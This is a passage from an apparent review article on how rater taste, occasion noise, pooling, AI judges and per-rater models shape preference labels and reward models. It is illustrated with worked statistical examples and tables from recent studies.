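This ratio doesn't come from repeated judgments, though, so a rater who finds one privacy prompt harmless and another alarming gets a high ratio even if they would give the same scores next week. Ghafouri and colleagues treat uniform scores within a theme as a sign of stable preferences, but such scores may only mean that the rater makes fewer distinctions.

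The upper limit of the scale could also link high ratings to low ratios. Suppose two raters see the same differences between five prompts on one theme, but one rater is 50 points stricter. The lenient rater scores them 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. The strict rater would score them from 90 to 130, but the scale stops at 100, so he or she gives one 90 and four 100s. Both raters also give a 0 to five harmless prompts on other themes.

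| | Variance within the theme | Variance of all ten scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 250 | 1,111 | 0.23 |
| Strict rater | 20 | 2,677 | 0.01 |

Both raters are consistent, yet the strict one has a far lower ratio. Dividing by the rater's overall variance widens the gap here because the strict rater's scores are nearly all at the two ends of the scale. A negative correlation could arise without any inconsistency, although the example doesn't prove that the scale caused the correlation of −0.65.

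The paper's analysis of what predicts the ratio supports this doubt. The published variance components are 0.036 for the theme, 0.008 for the rater and 0.026 for the remainder, so the theme accounts for about half of the variation and the rater for 11%. The ratio seems to depend more on which prompts a theme contains than on who rated them. Demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation.

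PluriHarms also tested whether filtering out the less consistent raters changes the majority verdict. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and recorded whether most of them rated a prompt above 50. Compared with draws from everyone, draws from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11%, and draws from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The paper's headline figure for the effect of filtering is 18.6%, which is close to the two counts added together (28 of 150).

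Any filter that keeps the stricter raters will change the verdicts on some borderline prompts, whether or not those raters are more reliable, so the new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### The objections Ghafouri and colleagues answer

Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, and that these inconsistencies vary with the wording and the kind of content. They offer this as a reply to the objection that raters are simply careless, and that clearer instructions and better screening would solve the problem. Random clicking is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a person can pass an attention check and still skim a greeting.

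Another objection is that a statistical model with extra terms for raters and items could absorb the inconsistency. They answer that the four types need different treatment, because a non-attitude contains no information about values, while a constructed preference contains some as long as the wording stays the same. They accept that when someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, training on that weak preference can be reasonable. They also say that systematic errors won't average out over many labels. Their main evidence for that is the 13-point gap, so this reply depends on how sound the inconsistency ratio is.

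They answer the objection that repeat judgments cost too much by estimating that repeating 5% of 10,000 labels, at 50 cents each, would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. That seems a modest cost for data that hardly any preference dataset has. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with 20 or more other items in between.

Ghafouri and colleagues say that human preferences are still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, although human feedback may, as some people expect, matter less as developers rely more on rewards that a computer can check. They also concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in other datasets or how much they affect trained models.

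As the paper notes, retests can't detect a consistent misreading of the instructions. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developer meant something else, will pass every consistency check. The three-way split counts this misreading as taste.

### Evidence that departures from the consensus repeat

Several studies have found that raters who depart from the consensus once are more likely to do so again in the same way. This would not be the case if disagreement were mostly noise.

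Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight people rate how similar two AI responses were, from 1 to 5. After a substantial delay, they rated some pairs again with the order reversed. There were 24 repeats for each of three questions:

| Question | Same score on repeat | Correlation between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 0.47 |
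| Similarity of form | 18 of 24 | 0.69 |
| Similarity of meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.45 |

No rater's repeat score differed from their first by more than one point, but two raters' scores differed by more than that in about a fifth of comparisons. Raters agreed with each other least on the question about meaning, yet they repeated their own scores most often on it. This is what we would expect if they had stable but different ideas of what makes two answers mean the same thing. The numbers are small, and judging similarity isn't the same as choosing the better response.

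*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) tested stability without repeating any item. Participants imagined themselves in about 30 emotional situations and answered 17 questions about each, such as how pleasant or fair it was. For each of the 41 people whose data passed quality checks, the researchers calculated how far their answers departed from those of others who rated the same situations. They then split each person's situations into two random halves. The average departures in the two halves correlated at 0.66, compared with about zero when the researchers shuffled the raters' identities.

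Differences in how harshly people rate do not explain the result. The correlation is calculated across the 17 questions, so it doesn't change if a person answers every question two points high. It also held (at 0.69) after the researchers removed differences in how widely people spread their answers.

The correlation of 0.66 overstates how much of any one disagreement is stable, because each half averages about 15 situations and averaging removes much of the noise. A habit that made up only 11% of the variance in a single departure would be enough to produce a correlation that high between the averages.

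Some of these habits, such as always reporting more effort than other people do, would also cancel out when one person compares two options. And since each person answered everything in one session, a mood that lasted an hour would look like a stable habit. The study shows that people depart from the consensus in patterned ways, but we can't use it to work out how much of a preference label is taste.

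Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, also found that a rater's habits are much easier to detect across many judgments than in one. Four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each decision. A classifier then tried to identify the annotator from items it had not been trained on. It was right 57.3% of the time with one annotation and 96.4% with the average of fifty, compared with 25% for guessing. It could use the wording of the explanations, so part of what it recognised was writing style. But the annotators also differed in their decisions. One chose "neither" most often, and another was the most likely to see a contradiction.

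*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by splitting the variance in a set of human labels by source. In its case study, disagreement came from both lasting differences between annotators and hard items, and certain pairs of annotators consistently agreed or disagreed.

A rater's inconsistency can have a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, then repeat the task later. The second time, the expert used much the same sequence of labels but started it one step earlier or later. Counting only matching labels would make this shift look like noise, although the expert's understanding of the stories had changed little. Because the study had a single expert, it shows only that this can happen.

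These studies are consistent with the low repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, because a person can have steady tastes and still change their choice on many pairs, especially close ones. In the face studies described earlier, taste and occasion noise each accounted for about a quarter to two-fifths of the variance in most social judgments. A similar split is plausible for preference labels, but nobody has yet measured it with enough raters.

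### Strain that many raters share

The three-way split assumes that one rater's bad day is unrelated to another's. That assumption fails if raters who share working conditions also share strain, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest. They expect strained raters to favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support over replies that move on to advice.

In their example, which uses invented numbers, a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing the supportive reply by 15 percentage points. The overall chance then rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 points. A reply that would have won half its comparisons now wins 53%, which gives it a lead of 0.12 in the reward model's scores. The lead is small for one pair, but it could recur across every prompt about distress.

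This effect might not show up as occasion noise in an ordinary retest, because a rater who repeated a judgment under the same workload would probably make the same choice. To detect it, researchers would need to retest raters under different conditions, such as after a break from distressing material.

The hypothesis is still untested in preference data. Its most direct prediction is that raters come to like supportive replies more as they see more distressing content. Testing this requires records that only developers and their contractors have. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a pilot study on three versions of a public AI model, but it would only check whether their measures of supportive language work. They say the hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed stable over time after researchers accounted for changes in topics, AI models and rating instructions.

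## What pooling labels from many raters removes and what it leaves

A developer who asks several people about the same pair can average out much of what is personal in their judgments. The shared component is the same for every rater, so averaging doesn't reduce it. Taste and occasion noise differ from rater to rater and partly cancel, so averaging over k raters divides their variance by k. The reliability of the average is the part of its variance that comes from the shared component:

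reliability of k raters = shared / (shared + rest/k)

A shared component of 40% is realistic for a single label. HelpSteer2's was 39%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which converts to 40%.

| Raters | Reliability | How often the average favours the consensus choice |
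|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 72% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.77 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 88% |

The last column uses the agreement formula from the section on comparisons. The correlation between the average and the consensus is the square root of the reliability. The figures assume that the developer can average the raters' underlying impressions. Votes contain less information, so a majority vote does slightly worse.

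Asking one rater ten times is much less useful than asking ten raters once each. Suppose 40% of the variance in labels comes from the response, 35% from the rater's taste, and 25% from occasion noise, the variation in a rater's judgments from one occasion to the next. Ten judgments by the same person reduce only the noise, so reliability rises from 0.40 to 0.52, and no number of further judgments by that person could raise it above 0.53. Adding raters from the same pool won't remove a bias that the whole pool shares.

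### Majority votes and vote shares

Suppose ten raters prefer response A to B by nine votes to one, and another ten prefer C to D by six to four. A developer who keeps the vote shares can fit a reward model that scores A 2.20 above B and C 0.41 above D. Taking the majority vote records both results as wins, which removes the difference between a near-consensus and a narrow split from the reward model's training data.

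According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many prominent systems use majority votes and treat the rest of the information as noise. *HPSv3* (2025), which trains a model to score AI-generated images, goes further by discarding whole pairs. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair in its main dataset, and the developers kept only those with an inter-annotator confidence above 95%. Such a filter removes many careless labels, but also the pairs on which people's tastes differ most.

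Whether a majority vote is appropriate depends partly on what the disagreement means. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) discuss how to evaluate classifiers, such as a model that flags abusive comments. If items have no objectively correct label, or if a mistake on an obvious item is worse than one on a borderline item, they recommend scoring the classifier against each rater separately and averaging the scores. Missing a comment that 90% of raters would flag then lowers the average score more than missing one that 60% would flag.

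Majority voting can also make labels less accurate on factual questions. Suppose only 40% of raters would notice that a response cites a book that doesn't exist. One randomly chosen rater misses the error 60% of the time, but a majority of three misses it 65% of the time. Resnick and colleagues show that a three-person panel can rank two classifiers in the wrong order when a single rater would rank them correctly.

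Vote shares from small panels are also unreliable. If the population splits 60–40, three raters will still be unanimous 28% of the time. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) compared models trained on vote shares from 3 to 100 annotators per item with models trained on majority votes. The number of annotators needed depended on how success was measured.

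Using a vote share requires little change to the training method. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) simulated five votes for each comparison and fitted reward models to the average, so three votes out of five gave a target of 0.6 instead of 1.

### When each pair has only one label

Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one label, so there was nothing to pool. Collecting one label per comparison can be a sensible use of a budget. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under certain assumptions about comparisons, a large enough budget is better spent on labelling new items than on relabelling old ones.

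The reward model then does the averaging. To be useful on new responses, it has to learn which features of a response tend to win rather than memorise a verdict for each pair. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, fitting the reward model is a logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features. If length is one of those features, Ana's labels push its weight up and Ben's push it down, even if they never judge the same pair.

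To a first approximation, the fitted weight is an average of the raters' own weights, with each rater counted in proportion to the number of labels they supplied. If pᵢ is rater i's share of the labels, and the raters' tastes are independent, then:

taste left in the pool = variance of one rater's taste × Σ pᵢ²

effective number of raters = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

The effective number is the number of equally active raters whose average would carry as much individual taste. In a pool of 40 equally active raters, each supplies 2.5% of the labels:

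40 × 0.025² = 0.025, so the effective number is 40

In a pool of 120, suppose 20 people supply 80% of the labels, or 4% each, and the other 100 supply 0.2% each:

20 × 0.04² + 100 × 0.002² = 0.0324, so the effective number is about 31

The pool of 120 people therefore leaves more individual taste in the reward model than the pool of 40. Recruiting another 100 occasional raters to share the same 20% of the work would raise the effective number of raters only from 30.9 to 31.1. A larger increase would require giving the 20 busiest raters a smaller share of the work.

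Collecting more labels from the same raters reduces occasion noise but not the effect of the raters' tastes. Occasion noise differs from label to label, so its variance in the pooled result falls in proportion to the number of labels. If 120 raters each label twice as many pairs, that variance halves, but each rater's share of the labels stays the same, and so does the effect of their tastes. Pooling 100,000 labels can remove almost all the occasion noise and still leave a result that reflects the tastes of a few dozen people.

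### How concentrated real pools have been

Anthropic's 2022 project is the model for the pool of 120. When Anthropic reviewed its crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, it found that roughly 20 of them had supplied about 80% of the data. That limits the effective number of raters to about 31, no matter how many others shared the rest, and the number would be lower if some of the 20 did much more than others. Anthropic later hired more people through Upwork, so the final pool may have been less concentrated.

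In *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a model that answers questions by searching the web, the top five of 56 contractors supplied about half of the data, which included written demonstrations as well as comparisons. The effective number of contractors was therefore at most about 18, which it would reach only if those five contributed equally and so did the other 51. For InstructGPT's team of about 40 contractors, the effective number was at most about 40.

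Community Alignment, the dataset by Zhang and colleagues, is far less concentrated. Its 3,603 participants completed a median of 26 conversations each, and nobody completed more than 249. Using conversations as a stand-in for labels, these figures imply that the effective number of raters is at least 188, and it is probably much higher.

These differences could be large enough to matter. If people's weights on length vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points per 100 words, the average weight in a pool with an effective number of 18 would typically be off by about 0.12 points per 100 words. A response 200 words longer than another would gain or lose 0.23 points because of who happened to be in the pool, enough to move an even match to 56–44. With an effective number of 188, the match would move only to about 52–48.

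The effective number of raters can be much lower for a particular subject than for the whole dataset. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own messages to the model and could choose any topic. If one person wrote nearly all the conversations about cooking, the effective number for cooking is close to one, and the reward model may learn that person's idea of a good recipe. Sending medical prompts only to a handful of doctors also lowers the effective number for medicine.

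### What a single reward model learns from different tastes

Pooling labels can reasonably be described as averaging raters' weights when their tastes differ only moderately. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes the general case. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. This usually includes the rater's identity, because developers pool labels without giving it to the model.

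They give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the information is extremely valuable to the few who need the grant. The table below adapts this example to three raters and shows how much each values three possible answers, on a common scale from 0 to 10.

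| Answer | Ana | Ben | Cam | Average utility | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the grant | 4 | 4 | 10 | **6** | 33% | −0.47 |
| Gives essay tips | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | **67%** | **+0.47** |
| Suggests campus visits | 5 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 50% | 0 |

The grant answer has the highest average utility. But Ana and Ben prefer both other answers to it, so it wins only a third of its comparisons. The labels used to train the reward model don't show how much Cam values it. The essay tips beat each of the other answers by two votes to one and receive the highest score.

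Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this is the general pattern. With unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a separate score for each response, the reward model ranks responses by their average win rate, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying calculation to Ernst Zermelo and give a short proof.

At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. If the model predicted too few wins for a response, raising its score would improve the fit, and if it predicted too many, lowering the score would. In the example, the fitted scores give the essay tips a 61.5% chance of beating campus visits and a 71.9% chance of beating the grant answer, which average to the actual 67%. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against the same set of responses, so the order of the scores must match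 the order of the win rates.

The win rate and average utility often give the same ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two rankings agree if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every response. Ordinary occasion noise might satisfy this condition. The grant answer violates the condition because people's opinions of it vary much more than those of the other two.

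No fitting method can solve the problem from comparisons alone. If Cam valued the grant answer at 5 instead of 10, its average utility would fall to 4.3, below that of the essay tips. But Cam would still rank the grant answer first, so every label would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method using only such comparisons ranks average utilities incorrectly for some population.

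Halpern and colleagues report that when each person makes only one comparison, for any method there is a population whose best achievable average utility is about η/2 times what the method delivers, where η measures how consistently people choose the response they value more. For the Borda winner, this ratio is at least about η in the worst case when η is large. Consistency makes the loss worse because the strength of raters' preferences shows in how often they switch, so perfectly consistent raters reveal only the order.

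Average utility isn't obviously the right target, though. Cam's 10 might mean the same as Ana's 6 if Cam uses bigger numbers, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues note the traditional complaint that it rewards bland answers.

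### Which alternatives were in the comparison

More awkwardly, a response's rank under the Borda count depends on which other responses are in the data. Suppose the AI model also generates two slightly worse versions of the answer about campus visits. All three raters prefer the original answer to the new versions, so the original's average win rate rises from 50% to 75%. The essay tips stay at 67% and fall to second place, although nobody has changed their mind and two of the three raters still prefer them to the campus visits.

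Near-copies are common because AI models often paraphrase the same answer many times. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. The developer must still decide how to measure similarity.

Majority voting would have avoided the problem in this example. If the developer fits the reward model to the majority vote on each pair, the model ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. The essay tips win all four of their contests. But taking the majority vote also discards the information that one rater in three strongly preferred the grant answer.

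Real reward models can depart from the Borda count because they calculate the scores for all responses from the same parameters, so improving the fit on one pair can worsen it on another. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model linear in fixed features can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every rater agrees on the order.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested hidden context in real data. Anthropic's raters judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and others by which was more harmful, and the combined training data don't show which criterion was used for each pair. The researchers trained reward models on each part of the data and on both together, then tested them on "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick an AI model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for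 52% of the prompts, the one trained on harmlessness for 4%, and the combined model for 25%.

They then trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one number. When responses were compared by average score, the model ranked the harmful answer higher for 32% of the prompts. Using the low end of each range, which penalises responses that different standards score very differently, reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%. The hidden context here was the instructions rather than the rater, but the mathematics is the same.

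A range of scores still doesn't show who prefers what. An even split may mean that everyone is indifferent or that two equal groups have strong opposite preferences, and one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Halpern and colleagues cite research showing that two comparisons per person can be enough under certain conditions. Models with a term for each rater need several labels from every rater for the same reason that one comparison isn't enough here.

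### An AI judge is a pool of one

Many developers use an AI model instead of people to label pairs. If one model supplies every label, its share of the labels is 1 and the effective number of raters is 1. Pooling repeated runs reduces the model's occasion noise, but its taste affects every label in the same way.

In Sunkavalli's study of twelve AI judges, described in the first section, a judge's severity cancels out when that judge compares two essays on the same prompt. By the published variance components, the essays then account for 72% of the variance, the judge's taste for 18% and noise for 10%. Averaging an unlimited number of repeat scores from the same judge would raise the essays' share only to 80%. Averaging one score from each of the twelve judges would raise it to 97%.

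That 97% measures agreement among AI models, not accuracy. All twelve judges correlated only moderately with the human scores. Sunkavalli concludes that, for the accuracy of a single judge, "replication sharpens a biased estimate."

Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, and reported the study in August 2026. The study also covered 1,400 English essays, each scored by two trained people. The gap in severity between the harshest and most lenient of the eleven AI judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the essay set. The gap between the two human raters was at most 1%. A range over eleven judges is naturally wider than a gap between two people, but the judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large as the humans'. Every judge was harsher than the human average on every set.

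The results on halo were less clear. The AI judges gave each essay a score for each of five skills, and Sunkavalli measured halo as how much these scores moved together after accounting for the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity. The planned comparison suggested that AI judges had more halo than trained people, but it compared Portuguese essays with English ones. When the judges scored the English essays on the same traits as the two human raters, the result reversed, and no judge had more halo than the human rater who showed more of it. Sunkavalli added this check after seeing the first result and considers the question unresolved. Asking for each skill separately roughly halved the halo among the cheaper models.

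A provider can also replace an AI judge with a new version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity changed in all of them:

| Change of version | Change in average score, out of 1,000 | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
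| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

The correlations barely changed, so most of the change was in severity, which cancels if the same version scores both responses but not if a developer scores one before an update and the other after it. The new versions may also have had different preferences, because two judges can correlate equally well with human scores while disagreeing about particular essays. The published figures don't show whether this happened.

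Despite these problems, an AI judge can be closer to the consensus than most individual people. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, asked 36 people to rate how well advertisements fitted the surrounding text. The ratings of a judge based on GPT-5 correlated more strongly with the group's average than those of 29 of the 36 people. Each person's ratings were compared with an average that left out their own.

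An AI judge that is better than most people can still leave more taste in a reward model than a pool of people would. Suppose the judge's taste has a tenth of the variance of a typical person's. A pool with an effective number of 31 raters reduces the variance of individual taste to about 3% of one person's, less than a third of what the judge leaves. This comparison ignores tastes the raters share, and a developer may still prefer the judge because it is cheaper or more accurate on facts.

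### Panels of AI judges

Using several AI models raises the effective number by less than the number of models suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The benchmark had 100 human labels for each item, and Kohli counted any departure from the human majority as an error. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish converts this into a number of independent votes:

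effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would provide only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes. The limit for human annotators on the same items was 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they matched the human majority 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have been right. Weighting the more accurate models more heavily made little difference. The panel also had only about two effective votes on a test of choosing the better of two responses.

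*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten openly available models, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors.

Counting every departure from the majority as an error is questionable when people disagree. Li and colleagues therefore compared the votes of 32 AI models with the full distribution of human answers on three language tasks. Depending on the task, the models' vote shares were about as close to that distribution as those of 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. Adding more models with the same average errors and correlations would raise these figures to at most 2.4 to 4.0 people.

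Choosing models that differ from one another helps somewhat. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two of them. The best replacements were often much less accurate individually but made different mistakes. The panels' effective size, measured by how varied their errors were, rose by 25% to 56%, and their accuracy improved slightly.

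## Reward models that represent individual raters

Pooling mixes all the raters' tastes into one set of scores. A developer who records who gave each label can instead add a term for each rater to the reward model. Models can pick up differences between people even without such a term. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three language-understanding datasets in which a few crowdworkers had written most of the questions. Models did better when also given the writer's identifier, and they could recognise the most productive writers from their questions. They often did worse on questions by writers absent from the training data, so they had partly learned the annotators instead of the task. These annotators were writing examples, not comparing responses, but a reward model can learn its raters' habits in the same way.

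Rater terms range from a single number per person to a separate model for each.

### Severity

Educational testers often use the many-facet Rasch model, which dates from 1989 and describes each rater by their severity. It gives the odds that a response receives a certain score and not the one just below it:

log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = quality of the response − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for score k

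Suppose a response has a quality of 1.5 and the difficulty and threshold are both 0. A rater of average severity (0) then has an 82% chance of giving the higher of the two scores, and a rater with a severity of 1 has a 62% chance.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied this model to ratings from OpenAI's summarisation research. Fifteen raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. AI models wrote most of the summaries, people wrote some, and others were an article's first three sentences. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale, which the researchers could detect because their version of the model has separate thresholds for each rater.

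Google's T5 had the highest raw average among the AI models, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both, and above the human-written summaries. Severe raters, including Rater 10, had lowered the raw average of one of these two models.

The new ranking is tentative. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who call their study a proof of concept, fitted the model separately to each source of summaries because they couldn't estimate a version that covered all of them. Scales fitted separately don't automatically share a zero point, so some of the changes in rank may come from the separate fitting.

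Correcting for rater severity also requires raters to score some of the same responses. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per response, and warn against letting one group score responses that nobody else scores. Without overlap, you can't tell whether a group's low scores come from harsh raters or bad responses.

Correcting for severity leaves a lot of disagreement. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted a similar model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 summaries. Its predictions still missed the actual scores by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. The model has no term for a rater's taste, and no model can predict occasion noise.

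For preference labels, severity cancels anyway. The correction is useful when developers train on scores, or compare AI models whose responses different people scored.

### Reliability

*A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out that the many-facet model treats every judge as competent. In that model, judges differ only in how easily they give a pass. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) also lets raters differ in consistency and adds a term for each rater's bias toward each person they rate. Because raters score every person on several criteria, this term resembles the supervisor's particular view of a manager in job appraisals.

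Another way to model reliability is to estimate how often each rater makes mistakes. Dawid and Skene published the standard model for this in 1979. If raters are judging whether responses are unsafe, each rater has a sensitivity (the share of unsafe responses they flag) and a specificity (the share of safe responses they pass). Nobody knows the correct answers in advance, so the algorithm starts with a guess, such as the majority vote. It estimates the raters' error rates from that guess, uses them to make a better guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

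Suppose Ana has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and Ben has 60% for both. Ana calls a response unsafe and Ben calls it safe. If half of all responses are unsafe, the odds that this one is unsafe are:

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 6 to 1, or 86%

A model that estimates each rater's sensitivity and specificity can choose an answer even when a majority vote would be tied. It requires several raters per response and a record of who they are. It captures severity, because a strict rater has high sensitivity and low specificity. But it counts any other departure from the estimated answer as an error, whether it comes from taste or occasion noise. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds terms for the items, including their difficulty and how easily raters can guess the answer.

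For preference labels, Liu and colleagues describe a simpler version that adds a slope β for each rater to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

If response A scores 1 point higher than response B, a rater with a slope of 3 chooses A 95% of the time, and a rater with a slope of 0.2 chooses it 55% of the time. Liu and colleagues point out that a single slope may be too simple, since a rater can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others. Some researchers therefore let the slope vary with the prompt.

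A rater can have a low slope without being careless. Suppose Cam always chooses the shorter answer, and length has no effect on the shared scores. Cam's choices are then unrelated to those scores, so Cam's slope is near zero, like that of someone who clicks at random. Having both raters judge the same pairs again would distinguish them, because Cam would make the same choices and the random clicker often wouldn't.

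### Taste

To represent Cam's preference, the model needs to know what Cam likes. Most methods give each response a score on several features and each rater a weight on each feature:

r(response, rater) = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + … + w_K × feature K

Suppose response A scores 3 for detail and 1 for caution, and response B scores 1 and 2. Ana's weights are 0.8 on detail and 0.2 on caution, and Ben's are the reverse.

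| | Score for A | Score for B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.6 | 1.2 | 80% |
| Ben | 1.4 | 1.8 | 40% |

*LoRe* (2025) learns the features from all raters' labels together, so developers don't have to choose them, and then learns a short list of weights for each rater. This is a low-rank model, which describes a large table of raters and responses with a few numbers for each rater and each response. For a new rater, it only has to learn the weights. A rater embedding is a similar list of numbers, but the reward model may combine it with the response in more complicated ways.

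These models capture tastes that recur across responses, such as a liking for detail, but not a rater's fondness for one particular response. They need several labels from each person. Some also need different people to judge the same prompts, which is why *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) could not use the PRISM dataset as it was collected.

Many raters supply too few labels to estimate their weights precisely. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, therefore estimate a range of possible tastes for each person. When a person's weights are spread over features that favour different responses, the model's prediction moves toward 50%:

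P(A beats B) = σ(average lead / √(1 + π × variance of the lead / 8))

With an average lead of 1 and a variance of 4, the chance that A wins is 65% instead of the usual 73%.

The most expressive option is to train a separate model for each rater. Chen and colleagues do something close to this by giving each of their four annotators a separate adapter, a small set of trainable parameters added to a shared language model. Each adapter learns only from one annotator's labels and explanations, so this approach needs a lot of data from each person.

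### How many labels a personal estimate needs

Suppose a pool of raters chooses the longer answer half the time on average, and Ana chooses it in 14 of 20 comparisons. Ana's rate is 20 percentage points above the average, but some of that is probably luck. Partial pooling shrinks the estimate toward the average:

estimated departure = observed departure × n / (n + noise variance / taste variance)

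Here n is the number of labels from that person. Say the raters' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so the taste variance is 0.1² = 0.01. A single choice, counted as 1 for the longer answer and 0 for the shorter, has a total variance of 0.25, which leaves 0.24 for noise. The ratio is 24, so Ana's estimated departure is:

20 × 20 / (20 + 24) = 9 points

The best estimate is that Ana would choose the longer answer 59% of the time, not 70%. The weight on the personal data grows with the number of labels:

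| Labels from the person | Weight on their own data | Typical error of their own rate | Typical error with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 22 points | 9.1 points |
| 20 | 0.45 | 11 points | 7.4 points |
| 50 | 0.68 | 6.9 points | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 0.81 | 4.9 points | 4.4 points |
| 200 | 0.89 | 3.5 points | 3.3 points |

Treating Ana as an average rater would have a typical error of 10 points. Ana's own rate becomes a better estimate only after 24 labels. Partial pooling, which takes a weighted average of Ana's rate and the average rater's, is better than either from the first label if the developer knows both variances. A participant's own rate would get a weight of 0.44 after 19 comparisons, the median number per participant in PRISM, and 0.74 after 67, the median in Community Alignment.

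A model needs more labels from each person when people's tastes are more alike. If the raters' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a person's own data get half the weight only after 99 labels. A model that estimates weights for several features has to estimate all of them from the same labels.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested partial pooling on the scores from 0 to 100 that 1,394 PRISM participants gave to AI responses. Raj first trained one reward model for everyone, then fitted a line for each person to convert its output into that person's scores:

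score = slope × reward + offset

The offset mostly reflects severity, and the slope reflects how widely the person spreads their scores. Raj compared ways of choosing this line by their error on ratings that the lines had not been fitted to:

| Line | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 points |
| Each person's own line | 23.73 points |
| Each person's line, shrunk toward the average | 23.33 points |

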